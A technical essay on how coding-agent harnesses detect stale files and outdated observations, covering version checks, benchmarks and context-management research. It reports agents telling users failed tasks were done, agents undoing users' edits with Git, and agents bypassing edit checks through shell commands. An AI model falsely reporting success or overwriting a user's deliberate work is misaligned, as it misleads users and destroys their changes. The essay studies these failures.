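Files usually change less often than a busy web page, but a coding agent goes much longer between reading a file and acting on it. It may open a file at the start of a session and edit it half an hour later. If the user saves changes to that file once an hour on average, the Poisson formula gives a 39% chance that it has changed in between. But a file is easier to check than a screen, because the harness can reread it in milliseconds and compare it exactly with what the agent saw.

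Many things can change a file during a session. The user may fix a line in an editor while the agent works. A formatter may rewrite spacing and quotation marks on every save, a build step may regenerate whole files, and switching to another branch in Git can replace hundreds of files at once. The agent causes some of these changes itself by running shell commands. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analyzed SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and found that the user made changes in 59.0% of them. Users and agents therefore often work on the same code, but this figure doesn't measure how often a user changes a file that the agent is about to edit.

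### A lost update

A lost update occurs when a program writes back an old copy of data, erasing a newer change. Suppose a ticket-booking project has a file, `limits.py`, with two settings, `MAX_PRICE = 600` and `MAX_SEATS = 4`. A user asks a coding agent to raise `MAX_SEATS` to 6.

1. The agent reads `limits.py`.
2. It reads several other files and plans the change.
3. The user lowers `MAX_PRICE` to 500 in an editor and saves the file.
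4. The agent writes out the whole file from the copy in its context, with `MAX_SEATS = 6` and `MAX_PRICE = 600`.
5. The harness replaces the file, and the price limit is back at 600.

Nothing in this sequence produces an error. The new file is valid code and contains the change the user asked for. Unless a test depends on the price limit, the user will notice the problem only by comparing the two versions.

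Rewriting a whole file is risky even if nobody else touches it, because the model may drop or alter lines as it copies them. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, calls this a common failure. In OpenDev, his open-source coding agent, the file-writing tool can only create new files, so the agent must use a separate tool to edit existing ones.

### Requiring a read before an edit

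A harness can keep a list of the files the agent has read and refuse to edit any others. Orchestral, a Python framework for building agents, does this. An agent that tries to edit a file it hasn't read gets an error message with instructions to read the file and copy the exact text it wants to change (Roman and Roman, 2026, *Orchestral AI*). The agent learns the rule from this error, so the prompt doesn't need to explain it.

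Requiring an agent to read a file before editing it prevents edits based on guessed contents. This rule would not have preserved the user's price limit, because the agent had already read `limits.py`. But it ensures that the harness has an earlier version to compare with the current one.

Harnesses differ in how much of the file the agent must read. OpenDev records every successful read, even of a few lines. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that accepts only a read of the entire file, so that the agent can't overwrite lines it has never seen. Its reading tool returns 2,000 lines by default, so the agent has to request more for a longer file. If a file exceeds the tool's size limit, the agent can't read it in full, and the harness suggests shell commands instead. The strict rule can therefore lead the agent to use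 the shell, where the harness doesn't enforce the rule.

A recorded read also doesn't prove that the model received every line. Fan and colleagues' harness cuts tool results to 24,000 characters, so it may record a full read of a longer file when the model received only part of it. If a read in OpenDev returns more than 30,000 characters, the model gets only the first and last 10,000. Harnesses may also remove old file contents from the context to save space but keep the record of the read.

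### Comparing timestamps or hashes

To detect a change, the harness needs a version token, which is a number, timestamp or hash that changes when the file does. A typical check combines it with the required read:

1. When the agent reads a file, the harness stores the file's version token.
2. When the agent asks for an edit, the harness looks for a stored token. If there is none, it rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file.
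3. The harness computes the file's current token. If it doesn't match the stored one, the harness rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again.
4. Otherwise, the harness makes the edit and stores the new token.

The harness needs a new token after each of the agent's edits because the edit changes the file. Without one, the harness would treat that edit as someone else's and reject the agent's next edit. If a formatter later rewrites the file, the harness will correctly reject the next edit, because the file no longer matches what the agent wrote.

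OpenDev uses timestamps. Let r be the time at which the agent last read the file, and m the file's modification time, which the operating system normally updates on every write. OpenDev allows the edit if

m ≤ r + 50 milliseconds.

If the agent reads `limits.py` at 10:00 and the user saves it at 10:04, OpenDev rejects the agent's edit because the file's modification time is later than the time the agent read it.

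The 50-millisecond tolerance allows for imprecise timestamps, but it also means the check misses any change made within 50 milliseconds after a read. A person is unlikely to save a file that quickly, but a formatter that starts when the agent saves a file could change it in that time if the agent reads it back immediately.

The allowance is also too short for file systems with the coarsest timestamps. Bui notes that FAT32, an old format still common on memory cards, rounds modification times to two seconds. If the system rounds up, a file saved just before the read can look newer than the read, and OpenDev rejects a valid edit. If it rounds down, a change made just after the read can look older, and OpenDev allows an edit based on the old contents. On a network drive, a difference between the server's clock and the computer's clock can cause either error.

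Some programs set a file's modification time to an earlier date. For example, a backup program may restore last week's `limits.py` with last week's timestamp. Since m is then earlier than r, the file passes OpenDev's check even though its contents have changed. A harness could catch this by storing m at each read and rejecting the edit if m has since changed, even to an earlier time.

Fan and colleagues' harness and Orchestral instead use a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the contents produces a different hash, regardless of the timestamp. A hash also avoids a common false alarm. If the user saves a file without changing it, or switches to another branch and back, the timestamp may be new but the contents are the same. A harness that relies on the timestamp then makes the agent reread the file unnecessarily. The harness has to read the whole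 file to compute the hash, but for ordinary source code this takes far less time than one call to the model.

Neither method detects a change made between the comparison and the write. OpenDev locks each file while writing, so two of its own operations can't write to it at once. But the user's editor doesn't check this lock and can save the file at any moment. If the comparison and the write are 10 milliseconds apart and the user saves once an hour, the chance of a save between them is about three in a million.

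Waiting for a user's approval can make that window much longer. If the harness compares versions and then asks the user to approve the edit, the comparison may be ten minutes old by the time the user answers. OpenDev asks for approval first, then passes the request to the editing tool, which compares the timestamps.

The user can also cause a lost update by saving an old copy of the file from an editor after the agent has edited it, which overwrites the agent's work. Many editors warn the user that the file has changed on disk, but the harness can't prevent the save. It can only detect the new version the next time the agent tries to edit the file.

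### Replacing exact text

The agent did most of the damage in the lost update by rewriting lines it had no reason to change. With a search-and-replace tool, the agent sends only the old text and its replacement. In the example, it would ask the harness to replace `MAX_SEATS = 4` with `MAX_SEATS = 6`. The user's new price limit would stay in the file, even if the harness made no other check.

The search also checks whether the lines the agent wants to change are still the same. If the user has already raised the limit to 5, the harness can't find `MAX_SEATS = 4`, and the edit fails. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the old text must match the file byte for byte, including spaces and line endings. It must also appear only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. Replacing every occurrence brings back some of the risk, because if the user has meanwhile added a separate `MAX_SEATS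 = 4` for group bookings, the harness will change that one too.

An exact-match check rejects an edit if the lines it covers have changed, but it doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the file. A check that compares the whole file's version rejects the edit after any change to the file, even far from the edit. The table shows how a harness would respond if it used each method alone.

| Change since the agent's read | OpenDev's timestamp rule | Hash of the file | Exact search text |
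|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes the line the agent wants to replace | Rejects the edit | Rejects the edit | Rejects the edit |
| The user changes another line in the file | Rejects the edit | Rejects the edit | Allows it and keeps the user's change |
| A program saves the file with the same contents | Rejects the edit | Allows it | Allows it |
| A backup program restores other contents with an old timestamp | Allows it | Rejects the edit | Rejects it only if the target text is gone |
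| The user changes a different file | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The better answer in the second row depends on what the user changed. If the user has only changed the price limit, rejecting the edit makes the agent reread the file for no benefit. But if the user has added a line further down that overrides `MAX_SEATS`, the agent needs to see it. Rereading takes little work, so it makes sense for a harness to use both a whole-file check and search-and-replace, as OpenDev, Orchestral, and the harness from Fan and colleagues do.

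Exact matching often fails, however, because models misquote the file by changing the indentation, dropping trailing spaces or writing special characters differently. OpenDev's original edit tool tried an exact match and then a match that ignored surrounding spaces, and it was OpenDev's largest source of "content not found" errors. Bui replaced it with nine methods that the harness tries in order, from an exact match to increasingly loose ones. He reports that this resolved the vast majority of failed edits.

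Looser matching makes the search less useful for detecting changes. One of the nine methods uses nearby lines as anchors. If the user has rewritten part of a block but not the lines around it, such a method could accept the new block as the one the agent meant and overwrite the user's work. OpenDev also checks the timestamp, so this would happen only if that check missed the change too. But a harness with loose matching and no version check would lose much of the protection that an exact search provides.

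### Edits through the shell

These checks all run in the harness's editing tool. If the agent changes a file with a shell command such as `sed`, the harness receives only the command and its output. Fan and colleagues' harness doesn't track which files a command has changed, and advises the agent to check with `git status`. An agent that has failed to edit `limits.py` with the editing tool can therefore still overwrite the file from the shell, along with any changes the user has made.

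If the agent later uses the editing tool on a file that a shell command has changed, the harness detects the change because the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one. It then makes the agent read the file again. This keeps the next edit from overwriting the shell command's changes, but it can't restore what the command erased.

Agents often use the shell even when other tools are available. Fan and colleagues found that one model, Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B, used the shell for 40.4% of its actions on the workspace in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. It did so for 71.9% in Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place on the command line. Many of these commands only read files or run tests, so the percentages don't measure how many edits bypassed the checks.

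Some models also do better with only a shell. Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model of its family in the study, solved 69.4% of the SWE-bench tasks this way, at an average cost of $1.11 per task, compared with 65.8% at $2.33 with the full set of tools. Mistral did worse without the other tools, and its success rate on the same tasks fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. Nobody else edits the files in these tests, so an agent loses no points for working without a check for outside changes, and the results don't show that editing tools are unnecessary.

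### A correct edit based on another file

Checking only the file being edited can't detect changes to other files that the edit depends on. Suppose the agent reads `limits.py` and `booking.py`. It sees in `limits.py` that `MAX_PRICE` is 600, in dollars, and decides to add a rule to `booking.py` that refuses any ticket priced above `MAX_PRICE`. Meanwhile, the user changes the project to store this limit in cents and sets it to 60000.

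When the agent edits `booking.py`, the file has not changed since the agent read it. The timestamp, the hash and the search text all match, so the harness makes the edit. The new rule compares a price in dollars with a limit in cents, so it allows any ticket up to $60,000.

Checks after the edit catch some of these errors. OpenDev notifies a language server, a program that analyzes code for editors, and waits up to three seconds for it to report errors. If the user had renamed the setting to `MAX_PRICE_CENTS`, the language server could report that `MAX_PRICE` no longer exists. But it can't detect the error when only the unit changes. If the project has a test that tries to buy a $700 ticket, that test would find the mistake.

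### When the agent repeats a rejected edit

Rejecting an edit helps only if the agent then rereads the file and reconsiders the edit. The old contents are still in its context, and it may resend the same edit without rereading the file. Each failed attempt adds another error message to the context and uses another model call.

If the agent makes the same failing call five times in a row, Fan and colleagues' harness tells it to stop, read the error and try something else. After eight identical failures, the harness ends the run. Only calls with exactly the same arguments count, so an agent that changes one space in its search text each time can continue until the 300-step limit.

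A "Text not found" error can mean either that the user has changed the file or that the model has misquoted it. The agent should read the file again in both cases, but it also needs to reconsider whether the edit still makes sense if the file has changed. A version check can distinguish the two cases. Orchestral returns an error stating that the file has changed since the agent last read it, with the times of the read and the change.

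Sometimes reading the file again doesn't help, because the check is wrong. Suppose `limits.py` is on a network drive whose clock is one minute fast. If the user saves the file at 10:00:00, the drive records a modification time of 10:01:00. Under OpenDev's rule, the file will look newer than any read before about 10:01, so the agent can keep reading it and failing to edit it for a minute. A detector that looks for identical calls in a row won't catch this loop, because the agent alternates between two different calls. Comparing the file's current contents, or even just its modification time, with those recorded at the last read would avoid the problem.

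A harness could also include the file's current contents when it rejects an edit, so the agent wouldn't have to reread the file before trying again. For a long file, this adds a lot of text to the context, and the agent still has to notice what the user changed.

### Agents whose users edit the code

An agent that knows about a user's edit must still decide how to respond to it. Tan and colleagues built the SWE-Touch benchmark to test this. A simulated user changes the code while the agent works on existing coding tasks.

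For each task, a separate agent writes the simulated user's edit, a small, plausible change that deliberately conflicts with the correct solution and is usually about seven lines in one file. Tan and colleagues keep an edit only if the task's tests fail with the edit alone and also fail when they combine it with the known solution. An agent therefore can't pass by leaving the edit in place and adding the known solution.

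When the agent reads or changes the relevant code, the benchmark applies the edit and sends a message from the user explaining it. This happens up to three times in a run. The user is confident at first and finally insists that the agent stop undoing the change. For a few tasks with no suitable edit, the benchmark sends only the message.

Tan and colleagues ran nine models three times on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

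| Model | Working alone | With the user's conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The average loss was 7.7 percentage points, but it varied widely between models of similar ability. MiniMax M2.7 was the third-best model when working alone and the second-worst with the edits. For GPT 5.5, the effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Judged by the majority of its three runs, it failed eight tasks it had solved alone and solved seven it hadn't.

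A change to the code is not enough by itself to cause the loss. In a control test with seven of the models, the simulated user made a helpful edit that was part of the correct solution, and the average score fell by only 0.1 points. With conflicting edits, the same models' average fell by 7.2 points. The two tests also differ in other ways, such as the helpful edit coming only once, but the gap is large.

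In the test closest to an unnoticed file change, the benchmark changed the code without sending the message, so the agent could find out only by checking the code. GPT 5.5 lost 1.0 point, Qwen 3.7 Max 2.5, GLM 5.1 4.0 and MiniMax M2.7 9.5. Tan and colleagues ran this version only once per model. Sending the message without changing the code moved scores by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, so only MiniMax M2.7's loss clearly stands out.

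All the agents in SWE-Touch worked through a shell, with no required reads or version checks. A hash comparison would have blocked edits to a file that had changed since the agent read it, and made the agent reread it. But this would probably not have prevented most of the failures, because in the main test the user's message had already told the agent about the change. Three of the four models did worse with that message than when the change was made silently.

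Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs where the model had solved the task alone but failed it when the user made edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had only partly corrected the problem. GPT 5.5 classified the runs, labeling each one twice and choosing the same main category in 94% of cases.

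Models failed in different ways. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the user's code in more than 70% of their failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in only 17.2%. Opus often undid the edit with Git and rewrote the code, but the rewritten code was the main fault in 37.9% of its failures.

Average losses were smaller on longer tasks, at 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE, partly because several models solved almost none of the DeepSWE tasks to begin with. Opus lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 points on DeepSWE, but that loss amounts to only five runs, since each of the 25 tasks was run twice.

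Agents score higher on SWE-Touch when they override the user, because the user in SWE-Touch is always mistaken. In ordinary work, an unexpected change may be deliberate, and an agent that removes it with Git then does the same harm as a lost update. Tan and colleagues recognize this and propose training agents on a mixture of helpful, incomplete and conflicting edits, so that they don't automatically accept or undo every change. If an edit conflicts with the task, the agent can also ask the user which to follow.

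### Tracking what a command has read

The harness could also cover the shell if it recorded which files each command opens. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, although its purpose is to save time. Coding agents often wait for slow tests and builds, so the system uses that time to predict the agent's next tool call and run it early in a private copy of the project. If the agent then makes that call, the result is already available.

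When TomasuLLM runs a call early, the result can be stale by the time the agent asks for it, because the agent may have edited a file in between. TomasuLLM therefore records the version of every file that the call reads. For shell commands, it uses Riker, a tool that traces which files the command and any processes it starts request from the operating system. The record also includes files that the command looked for and didn't find, because creating one of them can change the result as much as editing the code. For example, a test may have run with default settings because there was no configuration file.

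When the agent makes its actual request, TomasuLLM accepts the early result only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent has asked for the same call that ran early.
- Every file the call read still has the same version, and every missing file is still missing.
- The recorded output is complete and in the form that the tool normally returns.
- The system can still apply any changes the call made to its private copy.

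If any condition fails, TomasuLLM discards the result and runs the call again on the current files. In one session, it checked the syntax of `src/logic.js` early. The agent then edited the file, so the file's version no longer matched and TomasuLLM repeated the check.

A test that contacts a running server can end up testing old code even when the files on disk are current, because the server may have loaded its code before the latest edit. TomasuLLM therefore records the version the server has loaded separately from the file versions, and delays such tests until the server has restarted. If it can't trace everything a call depends on, it doesn't run the call early.

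Yu and colleagues reviewed 4,010 of these decisions from 18 long coding tasks and found none in which the system had accepted an outdated result, so the true rate is probably below 0.075%. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a renamed folder or a file that appeared after a failed search, and the system handled all of them correctly. Checking a call's dependencies took between 0.05 and 2 seconds, but the agents still ran about 1.3 times as fast on average. The agents worked alone in these tests, so the results don't show how well the system would handle edits by a user.

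TomasuLLM would still accept the faulty edit to `booking.py`, because it tracks which files a command opens but not which files the model relied on when it wrote the edit. The edit opens only `booking.py`, while the outdated price limit from `limits.py` is already in the model's context. Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by never running predicted edits early, because an edit's content depends on what the agent has read.

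A harness could instead check before each edit whether any file the agent has read in the session has changed. That would catch the change to `limits.py`, but it would also stop the agent for many changes that don't affect the edit. Suppose the agent read 20 files half an hour ago and each changes once every 10 hours on average. The chance that a particular file has changed is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has changed is 63%. To avoid most of these interruptions, the harness would need a record of the edit's read set, which is the files and values the agent based the edit on.

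## Old observations that remain in the agent's context

When a harness rejects an edit because the file has changed, it protects the file but leaves the old contents in the agent's context. A tool result is plain text, which the harness sends to the model again at every later step. If the file, price or record it describes has since changed, nothing in the text marks it as out of date.

Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a shop's code. The agent reads a configuration file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no. A check at edit time can't prevent this mistake, because the agent edits nothing.

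### Several versions of the same fact

Liu and colleagues call a context incoherent if at least one observation in it no longer matches its source. This does no harm until the agent treats the old observation as current. Reading a changed file again doesn't make the context coherent, because the old contents stay there alongside the new ones. An agent that has read a frequently changing file four times may have four versions in its context, and the model has to work out which one is current.

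In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reassigned a variable many times in one text and asked models for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was almost always right when the variable had only one value, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Newer models handle this simple case well. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly.

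Longer chains of changes still cause errors in recent models. In logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named a slot's current contents in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 and hit the output limit in 9 others. Both models were right in all 40 cases when they received the final state directly. Following these logs is much harder than choosing the latest of four file versions, because the model must work out each state from the one before. An agent faces a similar task if it reads a file once and then sees only a long series of edits.

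Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. In their simplified, one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight. If the current value has the score s_c and each of k old values has the score s_o, the chance of copying the current one is

e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + k · e^(s_o)).

If the current value and three old values have equal scores, the current value's share is only 25%. Every old version left in the context reduces that share, so removing old versions should help more than just adding a new one.

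Labeling an old value as outdated also helps. When a dialogue repeated an old value shortly before the question, Qwen answered with an old value in at least 75.5% of cases. This fell to 25.5% when the dialogue described the repeated value as no longer current. In a related test with such labels, GPT-4o never answered with an old value, so a label may be enough for stronger models.

The same competition occurs in memory systems that keep facts between sessions. *STALE* (2026) describes a case in which LightMem had stored both a user's old city, Seattle, and the new one, Austin. Given a question based on the false premise that the user still lived in Seattle, LightMem ranked the old memory first and no Austin memory higher than tenth. The answer began with advice about Seattle.

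### Summaries that lose the time of reading

When the context gets too long, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary written by a model. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that several widely used agent frameworks do this by default, and criticizes prose summaries for erasing the record of where information came from. If an agent read a $500 ticket price 60 steps ago, the summary may keep only the sentence "The ticket costs $500," and the agent can no longer see when it read the price.

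Summaries also drop some values entirely, and according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), specific numbers are among the first to be lost. If a price changes often, losing it can be safer than keeping it without a date, because the agent then has to look up the current price rather than risk buying based on an old one.

Some summary prompts are designed to prevent that loss. One in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has the model copy file paths, hashes, dates and other identifiers exactly, and remove outdated duplicates. Exact copying keeps the agent from misremembering a path, but it doesn't update a value that has changed since the agent read it.

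A summary can instead treat information differently depending on how quickly it goes out of date. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The method removes old coordinates and element references before summarizing, and keeps the latest screenshot and the last few steps in full. A number from a spreadsheet can stay in the summary with the name of its source file, so the agent can reread the file if it needs the number later.

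### Linking each observation to its source

To find out which parts of the context are old, the harness needs a record of where each part came from. Concord, the system of Liu and colleagues, keeps this record and uses it in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord stores its source, the source's version and the range the agent read, such as lines 1 to 50. It also stores where in the context the result is.
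2. **Invalidation.** When a source changes, Concord looks up every result that came from it. A result becomes invalid only if the change overlaps the range the agent read.
3. **Reconciliation.** Concord then replaces the old result with the new contents, adds a warning to it, leaves it out of later prompts, or makes the agent read the source again.

The version of Concord that Liu and colleagues tested replaces the old text in place if the new text is at least 78% similar to it, or has the same length and differs in only a few tokens (the word fragments that models process). After a larger change, it removes the old result and tells the agent to read the file again. Changing the shipping threshold from 100 to 50 is a small change, so Concord would write the 50 over the 100, and that result would contain only the current value.

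The agent's own conclusions are harder to correct. If the agent has already written "orders of 60 don't ship free" in a plan or a summary, that sentence stays in the context and contradicts the corrected file. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise such text. Revising it would require a record of the observations behind each conclusion.

### Comparing notices, diffs and replacement

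Liu and colleagues tested these remedies on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. For each question, they changed a fact in the documents, such as a name or a year, let the agent read it, and then immediately restored the original text. The agent was therefore likely to answer wrongly if it relied on its first reading, but could answer correctly if it read the document again.

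The table gives each model's number of correct answers out of 40 and the tokens used per task, averaged over the three models.

| What happens after the document changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness does nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 13,000 |
| The harness adds a notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 13,800 |
| The agent must view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 | 22,000 |
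| Concord replaces or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11,800 |
| For comparison, the document never changes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 7,600 |

A notice uses few tokens, but it works only if the agent acts on it. An agent using GLM 5.2 reread the file after the notice in 18 of 40 tasks and answered 17 of those correctly. It answered only 6 of the other 22 correctly. Requiring the agent to view the changes helped more, but used 69% more tokens than doing nothing. Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than that requirement.

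The perfect scores come from tests run under favorable conditions. Liu and colleagues' prototype detects only changes made through one patching tool, so it would miss changes a user saves in an editor. Each document changed at a convenient moment, and the agent's few tools gave it no other way to notice the change. Even with no failures in 40 tasks, a model's true failure rate under these conditions could be around 7%. The test also measures answers to questions, and an agent that goes on to edit files or place orders has more chances to rely on an old conclusion.

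### The cost of editing old context

Only replacement and removal interfere with prompt caching, and token counts don't reflect this. With caching, model providers can store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. This suits agents, whose context mostly grows at the end. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching reduced the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% with three large providers, and the wait for the first token by 13% to 31%. But if the harness changes an old result, the provider has to process everything after it again.

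Suppose the context has N tokens, the old result begins after the first p of them, and a cached token costs a fraction r of the normal price. Editing the result adds a one-time cost equal to about

(1 − r)(N − p)

uncached tokens. For a context of 100,000 tokens, an old result 20,000 tokens from the start and a cached price of one tenth, that is 72,000 tokens. A 200-token notice at the end costs 200. Adding a new copy of a 2,000-token file at the end costs 2,000, but leaves both versions in the context.

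An edit near the end of the context is much cheaper. If only 5,000 tokens follow the start of the old result, replacing it costs 4,500. A harness could therefore replace recent results immediately and, for older ones, add a new copy at the end. It could then delete the outdated copies the next time it summarizes the context, since summarizing forces the provider to reprocess the text anyway. Liu and colleagues report total tokens but not the effect on caching, so Concord's advantage could be smaller in money than in tokens.

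Leaving old results in the context also costs money. In the agent runs that *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) analyzed, reading cached text made up 82.4% of the cost, because each step incurs a charge for rereading the whole history. The paper proposes dropping old tool results from the cache while keeping more of the stored computation for the text that follows them. This saves money but may not fully remove an outdated value's influence, because the model processed the later text with that value in its context.

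Removing an old observation can also lose information the agent needs. *ReFold* (2026), which compares ways of shortening the context, counts file contents as irrecoverable if the file has since changed, because reading it again would return something different. Removing a stale observation is usually meant to discard the outdated contents, but an agent that has to explain what changed in the shop's settings needs both values, 100 and 50.

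### Letting the model decide when to read again

The simplest remedy would be for the model to notice that a result is old and repeat the tool call. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote conversations for 76 situations, from stock prices to archived records. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. For each case, at least five people judged which was better given how much time had passed, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

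Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55% on a measure where random choices would score 50%. Adding the time to every message raised some scores, but no model passed 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. The Qwen3 models mentioned the timestamps in their reasoning less than 4% of the time.

A general reminder that the environment may change had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped stronger reasoning models such as o3, and training on people's choices greatly improved several small models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge time better. Where a wrong value would cause serious problems, a harness can require a new reading once a value reaches a certain age, instead of relying on the model's judgment.

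### Marking outdated views of a document

Sometimes the agent's own tools keep an old copy of a file's contents. When an agent searches a PDF or spreadsheet, it often searches text that a program extracted earlier. If the agent then edits the spreadsheet, the extracted text still contains the old numbers, and a search returns them as though they were current.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this with hashes. The system stores the hash of the original file with each piece of extracted text, and recomputes the hashes after every batch of tool calls that may have changed files. If the agent has edited cell B12 in `budget.xlsx`, the hashes no longer match, so the system marks the extracted text as stale and starts extracting it again in the background. Until that finishes, a search can still return the old value, labeled as stale. The agent can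 then open the spreadsheet directly or wait.

The label arrives with the value, so the agent doesn't have to connect a notice to something it read 30 steps earlier. But the label covers only new readings. A result from before the edit keeps the label "current" unless the harness also goes back and changes the context.

Hua and colleagues compared agents that could use both the original files and the extracted text with agents that could use only one of them. They used the benchmarks OfficeQA Pro, which has 133 questions about US Treasury bulletins, and APEX-Agents, which has professional tasks that often require editing files.

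| Benchmark and model | Both | Originals only | Extracted text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.3 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

Agents did best in every row when they had both the extracted text and the real file, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't test the stale label, because the system tracked hashes whenever the agent had extracted text. The Treasury bulletins are also a fixed archive, so their extracted text should not have gone out of date. The benefit seems to come from searching the text and then working on the real file.

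In a separate test on 57 file-editing tasks, agents that could view a list of their changes before submitting scored 2.5 to 8.5 points higher. The list gives the agent an up-to-date view of its own work, but it doesn't show which earlier observations the changes have made outdated.

### Observations that are old when they arrive

An agent can read a page again and still receive an old version, because the tool may return a stored copy. The gap between observation and action then dates from when the tool fetched the page, which may be long before the agent requested it.

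Web search tools often return old copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put pages with secret codes on their own servers, changed the pages, and asked AI services about them again. They could tell from the answers which version each service had used, and from the server logs whether it had fetched the page. OpenAI's search tool began to return the new version after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could return the old one for a day or more. All three reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another.

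Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated. When a page had failed to load and then recovered, Anthropic's tool kept reporting it as broken throughout a test of up to 11 hours.

Chen and colleagues also asked for public values that only increase, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so that they could tell how old each answer was. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. If a price changes once a day on average, an eleven-hour-old copy has a 37% chance of being outdated, compared with 0.008% for a page fetched 6.51 seconds ago.

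Websites have little control over this. They can send an instruction not to store a page, but OpenAI's and xAI's tools ignored it. Anthropic's tool began to follow it on the test pages in mid-October 2026. Anthropic's tool also returns the time at which it fetched each page, which the other services didn't do in these tests. A harness can use that time to refuse a purchase based on an eleven-hour-old price. If the service doesn't return a fetch time, the harness can at best record when the answer arrived, which makes an old page look new.

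Screenshots can also come from a stored copy. In *browser_take_screenshot (cursor-ide-browser MCP) serves cached PNGs that disagree with browser_snapshot*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a test page that switches between two lists every three seconds. The user captured the page's structure and a screenshot eight times over 12 minutes. In the sixth capture, the structure contained the second list, but the screenshot showed the first. In the seventh, the reverse was true.

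The test alone doesn't prove that the screenshots were old. The user points to five identical images in a row, but a page with only two states will often produce identical images, and the page could have switched states between the two calls. However, a reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the bug and advised users to rely on the page's structure. Cursor already tells agents not to act on screenshots, so the more likely harm is a false report, such as an agent offering an old image as proof that a fix works. The bug could also cause a check that compares two screenshots to miss a change, because both could be copies of the same stored image.

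### When the agent has the current state and ignores it

An agent can receive a fresh observation and still follow an older one. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing a tool between two tasks. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting in a calendar service and correctly lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`. The agent receives the new tool definition with its next task but writes `attendees` again. The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting without participants, and the agent reports success.

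Across six models, agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases when the documentation was complete. Agents whose earlier task used the old version succeeded in 49% of cases, even when the current definition listed the new field or value. They copied their earlier call, and they looked up the documentation first in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they told the user the task was done.

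Announcing the change barely helped. Having the agent read back the saved meeting helped, but took more than twice as many model calls. Most of the models were small or fast, and the service accepted the old field, which hid the error, so agents may do better with stronger models or stricter services. Still, the result suggests that a harness should also treat the agent's own earlier calls as possible sources of outdated information.

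In the calendar case, the old field is wrong. A conflict between two current sources is harder to judge. At the start of each session, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI read a file of developers' instructions for working on the project. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied what happens when the code has changed but this file hasn't. For example, the file may contain an instruction to write progress messages with `print` although all the existing code now uses `logging`. A version check doesn't catch this conflict because the agent has read the latest version of both the file and the code.

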